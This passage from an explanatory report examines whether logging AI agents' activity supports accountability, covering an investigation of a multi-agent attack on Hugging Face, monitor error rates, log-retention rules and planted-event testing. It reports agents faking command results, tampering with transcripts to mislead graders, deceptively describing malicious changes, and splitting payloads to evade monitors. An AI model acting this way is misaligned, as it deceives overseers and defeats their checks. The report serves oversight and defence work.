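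The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. On the last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, about as fast as 1.2 million people reading at once. At that speed, reading all the transcripts once would take about ten minutes, under the same assumption about their length.

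The three investigators ran 12 searches of the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. In each stretch of text, a language model listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages and chosen parts of many transcripts, usually parts that a model had picked out.

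The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript. The transcripts were exceptionally long and the models searched them many times, so routine screening should be far cheaper. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, asking a model one question about a 10,000-word transcript would cost just over a cent.

Wijk and colleagues believe they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI, but they write that their AI readers had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some results depended heavily on the wording of the question. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear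 interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the 12 searches the investigators had no time to read much of it. A security officer in the 1980s would have had the same problem with a report generator that printed too much.

A model can also miss evidence because it wasn't given the transcripts that contain it. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages to their writers, and a larger check by OpenAI then indicated that those transcripts contained only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set, and a model traced 99 of 100 sampled messages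 to a likely writer. The investigators discovered only then that agents had successfully faked the results of some commands.

### How much is left for people?

Suppose that a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, ten of which are harmful. A language model reads every run, detects 90% of the harmful ones, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The number of runs it flags each day is:

10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

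If a person takes five minutes to check each flagged run, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, so the company needs between ten and eleven full-time readers. Reading every run in full would take about 83,000 people, if each run contains 10,000 words.

Because harmful runs are so rare, more than 99% of the flagged runs are harmless, as with the intrusion detectors of the 1980s. The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

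| False-alarm rate | Runs flagged per day | Time to check them | Full-time readers | Flagged runs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 834 hours | 104 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 84 hours | 10.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 109 | 9 hours | 1.1 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 19 | 1.6 hours | 0.2 | 47% |

One search by Wijk and colleagues gives a rough idea of a real false-alarm rate. They looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the misbehaviour around them. The search returned ten examples, of which three to six were genuine. If each false example came from a different transcript, the model wrongly flagged 0.3% to 0.5% of the 1,300 transcripts. At 0.4%, the company with a million runs would need about 42 readers. The numbers are small, though, and these transcripts were full of hacking and cheating, so an ordinary day's runs might cause fewer false alarms.

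Five minutes per flagged run is also optimistic. A person reads about 1,250 words in that time, an eighth of a 10,000-word run, so the reader must rely on the model to pick out the right entries. Reading each flagged run in full would take 40 minutes, and the company would need 84 full-time readers instead of 10.5.

A company with fewer staff has to depend on the ranking. At five minutes per run, two readers can check 192 runs a day. If they choose at random from the 1,009, they will find fewer than two of the nine harmful runs on average. They could find most of the nine if the model ranks the harmful runs near the top.

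The same error rates would make review manageable for a smaller collection. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, six of them harmful. A model with these error rates would flag about 146 runs, which one person could check in 12 hours. If the model's mistakes were independent, it would have about an 81% chance of catching at least one run from each of the three incidents.

### Measuring what the model misses

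Staff read the flagged runs, so they can count how many are false alarms. Misses are much harder to count. In the example, the model misses one harmful run a day, which leaves it among almost 999,000 runs that nobody has opened. If staff read 1,000 of those at random, they have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

The usual alternative is to plant harmful runs and see how many the model finds, as TRW did with a single intrusion in its trial. If the model finds 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for runs of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. But people can only plant the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and until 2026 few would have thought of hundreds of agents cooperating through a software store.

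In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, an early search for deception missed the faked command results. After the investigators came across some examples, they searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 transcripts with faked results. Even that search missed some faked results, including those from the agent that had started the message board.

More encouragingly, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that if the company's current monitoring of models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that a second model reviewing its coding agents' riskier commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

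These results suggest the tools can recognise a major attack. But OpenAI acknowledges it used hindsight to improve its retrospective searches, and gives no false-alarm rate with either claim. A monitor that caught the attack but also paged the team about a thousand harmless runs would be much less useful, especially to a team that had already misjudged genuine warnings.

### Mistakes a model reader is likely to make

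A language model's summary can leave out the detail that matters. In July, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as temporary diagnostics. The model that summarized this for the investigators did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. When they asked another copy of the model to check, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Someone who read only these summaries could have mistaken a break-in for a misunderstanding.

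Tool designers have responded by linking each summary to its source. The reports described in Transluce's *Docent Agent* cite every run behind each claim, and AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps people check their interpretation of a run against its transcript. Links make it easier to catch a false statement, but they can't show what the summary omitted. Checking them also takes time. Wijk and colleagues tried to spot-check their models' work and found it difficult because both the transcripts and the analysis were hard to follow.

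The model reading a transcript may also share the agent's blind spots. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for the investigators, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have.

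A company can reduce this risk by having two different models read every run. If each misses 10% of harmful runs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%, but if they miss the same runs, the figure stays at 10%. Adding the second model would take more human time as well as more computing, because checking every run that either model flags could nearly double the number of false alarms.

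Much of this monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this reasoning helps detect misbehaviour today but may become less useful as training methods change and models grow.

Agents may also write text meant to influence the model that reads their logs. The agents in the July attack believed, wrongly, that a model would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, which gave them a reason to make the transcripts misleading. OpenAI reports that models sometimes printed text designed to mislead automated graders. No wording could have made a 1988 detection program ignore a failed login, but a language model processes the agent's words as language, so a well-chosen sentence might influence its verdict.

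About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained faked command results. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI has said that the tampering it observed left its monitors' logs intact. Both findings can be true if the agent had arranged for the machine to return a false result and the software accurately recorded what the machine returned. Any human or machine reading the transcript would then see the false result.

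The faked results were small tests and easy to spot, and agents had to set up the trick earlier in the transcript, where a reader could see it. Both OpenAI and the outside investigators found little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than automated ones. This is a good reason for people to read some transcripts, including some that the model classified as harmless.

### How much do developers monitor?

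OpenAI aims to monitor models' reasoning in all workloads where they are connected to tools. By August 2026 it had extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models and to coding agents used by its staff. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage, among other things.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. Time to discovery can be longer, because the 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the activity rather than when the agent acts. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This new rule changes what happens when staff aren't sure, since in June they had let the test continue.

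The plan doesn't give the share of these workloads that the monitors already covered. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the outside group METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally. Even complete coverage would mean only that a model had processed every run. A company could report that it monitored everything whether its staff checked every flagged run or one in ten.

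## What can an accountability claim rest on if nobody reads the log?

A company that calls its AI agents accountable because it logs everything they do could mean that it will detect misbehaviour, that the log deters misbehaviour, or that it could later reconstruct what happened. An unread log doesn't help with detection. It may deter people as long as they believe somebody reads it, and it can be almost as useful for reconstruction as a log that somebody reads every day.

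Under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard for businesses that handle card data, logs are used both to detect break-ins and to reconstruct them, and only early detection depends on daily review. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) says that without logs, nobody could determine what happened in a break-in or which data the intruder had reached. It adds that reviewing critical systems' logs daily helps an organisation find a break-in early and limit the damage.

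### The chance of detecting one act

To detect an act from a log, an organisation has to record it, examine the record and recognise the problem. Suppose that a system records 90% of harmful acts, that staff examine 5% of the records, chosen at random, and that they recognise half of the problems they see. If each act leaves one record, the share of harmful acts they detect is:

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.25%

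The percentages are made up, but they show which improvements would help most:

| Change | Calculation | Acts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.25% |
| Record every act | 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Recognise every problem seen | 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 | 4.5% |
| Examine half the records | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 22.5% |

A company that moves from 90% logging to complete logging can truthfully advertise the change, but it will detect only one more harmful act in every 400. Staff also have to keep the record until somebody examines it, and then act on what they find. If they manage these steps 95% and 80% of the time, respectively, then with 90% logging they detect 2.25% of harmful acts but act on only about 1.7%.

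The calculation is too pessimistic for a site that chooses well which records to examine. If a ranking program puts 60% of the recorded harmful acts into the 5% of records that staff examine, they detect 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27% of all harmful acts. Repeated misbehaviour is also easier to catch. At 2.25% per act, a person who commits 31 violations has a slightly better than even chance of being caught at least once. But this holds only if each act has an independent chance of being caught. If the system never records successful file openings, Dan Devious's program can copy Nick Naive's mail every day for years without being detected.

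Language models can examine far more records than people can, but the later steps still limit detection. At the company with a million runs a day, two readers who chose at random from the runs its model flagged would detect about 17% of all harmful runs (0.9 × 0.19), even if they made no mistakes.

Failing to act on a warning can waste all the work that produced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI failed to act on several of the early warnings about its agents.

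### Whom can a log deter?

A log deters potential wrongdoers only if they believe that somebody uses it. The National Computer Security Center therefore held that ordinary users had to understand that the audit mechanism existed and how it affected them, and it counted them among the mechanism's users for that reason.

Suppose an employee could make $1,000 by selling a customer's file and thinks he has a 2.25% chance of being caught. If he cares only about money, a penalty will deter him only if it exceeds $1,000 ÷ 0.0225, or about $44,000. If he thinks the chance is 50%, a penalty of just over $2,000 is enough. This shows why a small chance of discovery may deter someone who would lose a well-paid job but not someone who expects only a warning. Few people calculate like this, though, and most employees wouldn't sell the file anyway.

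Deterrence depends on staff believing that someone reads the log, so a company could in principle deter them with a log that nobody reads. This would work until somebody broke a rule, suffered no consequences and told a colleague. The belief lasts longer if the company does review the log, staff know that it does, and they occasionally see a review lead to action.

This argument fits AI agents badly. An employee who is caught has to live with the consequences, but an agent's run ends whether or not anybody reads the log, and the next run usually starts with no memory of the last. A developer who finds misbehaviour can retrain the model, which may well improve later runs, but retraining works by changing the model and doesn't require any agent to have feared it.

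Agents may still behave differently if they expect somebody to read their logs. The evidence so far suggests that one response is to hide what they are doing, as when agents in the July attack on Hugging Face faked command results. IT Brief Australia describes an internal OpenAI coding agent that tried to obscure suspicious content and split the work of building a payload into small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. The agent eventually switched to an approach that complied with its constraints.

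OpenAI decided that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop, so the clearer instructions achieved part of a deterrent's purpose without any threat.

It is also unclear whether developers should tell models how closely they are watched. A commenter on OpenAI's post *How we monitor internal coding agents* suggests a sufficiently capable model would assume somebody monitors everything and would work around it, so publishing the details might do little harm. If so, publishing them would also do little to deter the model.

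The argument works much better for the agent's operator. The people who write an agent's instructions, switch on automatic approval or ignore an alert could lose their jobs and reputations, and their company could lose customers and money. But unlike an ordinary user of a 1980s mainframe, the company controls its own log. If it fears what the log might show, it can record less, delete records sooner or avoid reading them.

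The law can strengthen the temptation not to look. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the EU AI Act's duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. A deployer that has "identified a serious incident" must immediately inform the system's provider and then the authorities, among others. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must also stop using the system for the time being. A deployer that never looks will seldom identify a risk or an incident, so these duties will seldom apply to it. The same paragraph requires deployers to monitor the system, which should prevent deliberate ignorance, but only if somebody outside the company checks that they do.

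### Reconstruction without a regular reader

Anthropic's review of its security tests is a well-documented case of a log that became useful later. Its staff searched the stored runs in July 2026, about three months after the first break-ins.

Anthropic could then describe each incident in detail from the transcripts. In the first, the made-up company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

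One victim was a security company whose scanner had installed the package to check it for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. The model did not know the company existed when it published the package, so no list of intended targets would have included it. Without a record of the run, Anthropic might not have known whom to warn.

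The reconstruction could not make up for the delay. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, so anyone whose credentials an agent took in April went at least 12 weeks without knowing they needed to change them.

Reconstruction worked here partly because Anthropic had recorded the text of the runs, not just the names of the tools, and had kept the records for longer than it took to discover the problem. A 30-day retention limit would have removed every record from April by the start of the review, and a 90-day limit would have removed those from before 24 April. Reconstruction also depended on a prompt from outside the log, in this case OpenAI's disclosure about its own agents.

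Even a successful reconstruction may be incomplete. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face limits its account to the actions it was "able to recover", which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters spread over four and a half days. The agent had split up and encrypted many of its payloads. Hugging Face deciphered most of them using language models, mainly the freely available GLM-5.2.

An intruder who stops a system from writing records may leave an obvious gap in the log, which the National Computer Security Center regarded as a possible sign of a break-in. An investigator can use the gap to decide when to look elsewhere for evidence, but only if someone notices it.

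### What the rules require

Current rules differ in whether they require an organisation to record events, keep the records or review them. The table compares five of them.

| Rule | Recording | Retention | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | System must be able to log events automatically | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Not covered | Providers keep logs for at least six months | Not covered |
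| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Not covered | Deployers keep logs for at least six months | Deployers must monitor the system, but the text doesn't mention reading logs |
| NIST control AU-6 | Left to a separate control, AU-12 | Not covered | Required, at an interval the organisation chooses |
| PCI DSS requirement 10.4 | Left to other parts of requirement 10 | Left to other parts of requirement 10 | Required daily for the most important logs |

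Under Article 12, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*). Like the Orange Book's rule for class C2, this requires the system to be capable of recording. It doesn't require anybody to switch the recording on, though a regulator might reasonably object to a log that was always off. The system must be able to record events that help identify risks, track its performance after sale, and support the deployer's monitoring.

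The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Such a log at least identifies the people who were supposed to check the system's work, though it can't show how carefully they checked.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or put their names on them. Deployers have a parallel duty under Article 26. Six months would have covered Anthropic's April incidents, but not OpenAI's later search, which went back more than ten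 months.

Article 26 comes closest to requiring someone to read the logs. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The monitoring duty could amount to regular review if the instructions include daily log checks, but if they only involve watching a dashboard for errors, a deployer could presumably comply without reading the logs.

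None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12* takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will not cover many ordinary office and programming agents.

Under AU-6, a security control published by NIST, the US standards agency, an organisation must review its records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report the findings to named people or roles, and adjust the amount of review when the risk changes. The organisation decides how often to review and what counts as unusual. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces the control for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. FedRAMP specifies where a company must generate records under AU-12, but it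 gives no review interval for AU-6 and refers companies to its separate rules on detecting vulnerabilities.

Of these rules, PCI DSS has the strictest requirements for reading logs. According to WithPCI's *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily*, an unofficial copy of the standard with commentary, a business must review all security events every day, along with the logs of systems that handle card data, other critical systems, and servers that perform security functions. For everything else, the business sets the interval through a risk analysis, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* explains. Staff must deal with any anomalies they find, according to WithPCI's *10.4 Audit logs are reviewed to identify anomalies or suspicious activity*. Businesses must also keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three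 months immediately available.

Software does much of that daily review, and since 31 March 2025 businesses have had to use automated tools for it. Assessors check the review by reading the business's policies, observing its processes and interviewing its staff. They would probably notice if nobody reviewed anything, but they are less likely to notice if staff dismissed every alert without thinking, because the test doesn't measure how many real problems the review finds.

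In the detection calculation, Article 12 affects the share of acts recorded, Articles 19 and 26 affect the share of records kept, and AU-6 and PCI DSS affect the share examined. None of the five rules sets a minimum for the share of problems that reviewers recognise, so an organisation could comply with all of them and still detect nothing.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a failure to exercise oversight. For example, a log could show that an agent asked for and received approval, but not whether the person who gave it had the authority or information to refuse.

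### How could an outsider test the claim?

An outsider who hears that a company logs all its agents' activity cannot tell how much misbehaviour the company would detect. Four kinds of evidence would make the claim easier to test.

The simplest basis for an accountability claim is published review coverage, the share of recorded activity that a person or an automated system reviews within a stated time. OpenAI has given a figure of this kind. According to IT Brief Australia, less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents goes unmonitored, mainly in unusual or local set-ups. That figure excludes research runs, such as those that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that publishes a coverage figure also has to state which agents it includes.

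It also has to give separate figures for models and people. At the company with a million runs a day, those would be 100% for models and about 0.02% for people.

Time to discovery is harder to interpret because it can be measured only for incidents that somebody discovers. Suppose a company finds 10 incidents, each one day after it happened, and misses another 40. It reports an average of one day. If it then searches its old logs properly and finds the other 40, each 100 days after it happened, the average rises to about 80 days, even though the company has become better at finding incidents.

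Planted test events avoid this problem because the tester knows how many there were and when each one happened. The National Computer Security Center already expected testers to look for flaws that could corrupt the audit trail and to check whether the trail accurately reflected the events it should contain, but those checks test only the recording. Testing review and response as well would require planting harmless imitations of misbehaviour without warning the reviewers, then counting how many led to a suitable response and measuring how long each response took.

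A small number of planted events can be enough to test reviewers. A company that detects 2.25% of harmful acts would find only about two of 100 planted events, so the test would quickly show that it misses most of them. If reviewers find all of 29 planted events, the tester can be 95% confident that they detect at least 90% of events of that kind, because a team with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 29. To support a claim of 99% with the same confidence, they would need to find all of 299 planted events.

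Planted events are also a better test of a monitor than the problems staff happen to report. According to a second commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's post says that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, plus other behaviour. That is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they notice. If they missed a subtle act of sabotage and the monitor didn't flag it, the miss would not count against the monitor.

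The fourth kind of evidence is outside sampling, in which an independent reviewer chooses records from the company's log. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare misbehaviour. If harmful runs were as rare as the six in Anthropic's review, the reviewer would need to read about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Sampling is much better for checking what the company says about its reviews. If the company says that its staff properly considered every flagged run, an outsider can pick 59 of them at random and ask for the evidence behind each decision. If staff had neglected 5% of the flagged runs, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests what to ask for. It lists what is needed beyond an organisational chart: a named reviewer,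 the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

The company should not choose what the outsider can see. OpenAI did so, according to Fortune, when it asked METR and Redwood Research to look at a single week. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. Even with that access, a reviewer needs a way to tell whether the log is complete. One method is to sample a separate record, such as network traffic or bills for computing time, and try to match each item to a run in the log.

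A company that used all four methods could make a far more informative statement. For example, the company could report that its agents carried out 30 million runs in September, that a model read 99% of them within an hour, and that staff reached a decision on 95% of the flagged runs within a day. It could add that staff found 87 of 100 events planted by an outside tester, half within three hours, and that the tester had chosen which records to inspect. Each part of this statement could turn out to be false, which makes it more useful than a promise that everything is logged.

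### Cost, privacy and review for show

Reviewing logs costs money that a company could spend on preventing misbehaviour. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before its tests began could have helped prevent its incidents, and a working barrier would have done more for the victims than any review. But Anthropic and its testing partner thought they had such a barrier, and Anthropic also says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal their mistake sooner.

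The cost of reading logs depends heavily on whether people or a language model do it. WithPCI's copy of the card standard says that manual review is difficult "even for one or two systems" because of the amount of data. Screening by a language model is much cheaper. It costs just over a cent per 10,000-word run, so a small company with 1,000 runs a day would pay about $13 a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its staff would have about one run a day to check. The company with a million runs would pay about $13,000 a day and need ten or eleven readers, but presumably it would also earn more from its agents. Outside testing has fixed costs that are harder for small companies to afford, so it makes sense to require it first where an agent could do serious damage.

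Privacy is a harder objection, because an agent log may contain a user's medical questions or an employee's private messages. OpenAI's monitor has access to the full conversation history of its internal coding agents, while people see only the interactions that appear problematic. This protects most users, but it means nobody reads a random sample of the other runs, which would help show what the monitor misses. A company could compromise by having a few people read a small random sample with the names removed. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that notice doesn't make every reading of their messages acceptable.

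Outside review raises the same concern, because reviewers would see information about customers and victims. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could examine the rest without publishing them. The public would then have to trust the reviewer's conclusions, which is better than trusting the company's.

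The last objection is that any published measure will encourage review for show. A company with a coverage target can reach 100% by running a cheap model over every log and ignoring its output. It can shorten its average time to discovery by not searching old records. Staff who must decide on every flagged run within a day can meet the deadline by dismissing them all without reading them.

Planted events are the hardest of these measures to satisfy without actually reviewing the logs, if someone outside the company chooses them and changes them often. Staff who dismiss every flagged run will also dismiss the planted ones, and the tester will see this in the results. A company could still train its monitor to recognise the tester's habits, so a good score would be strong evidence only about misbehaviour that resembles the tests.
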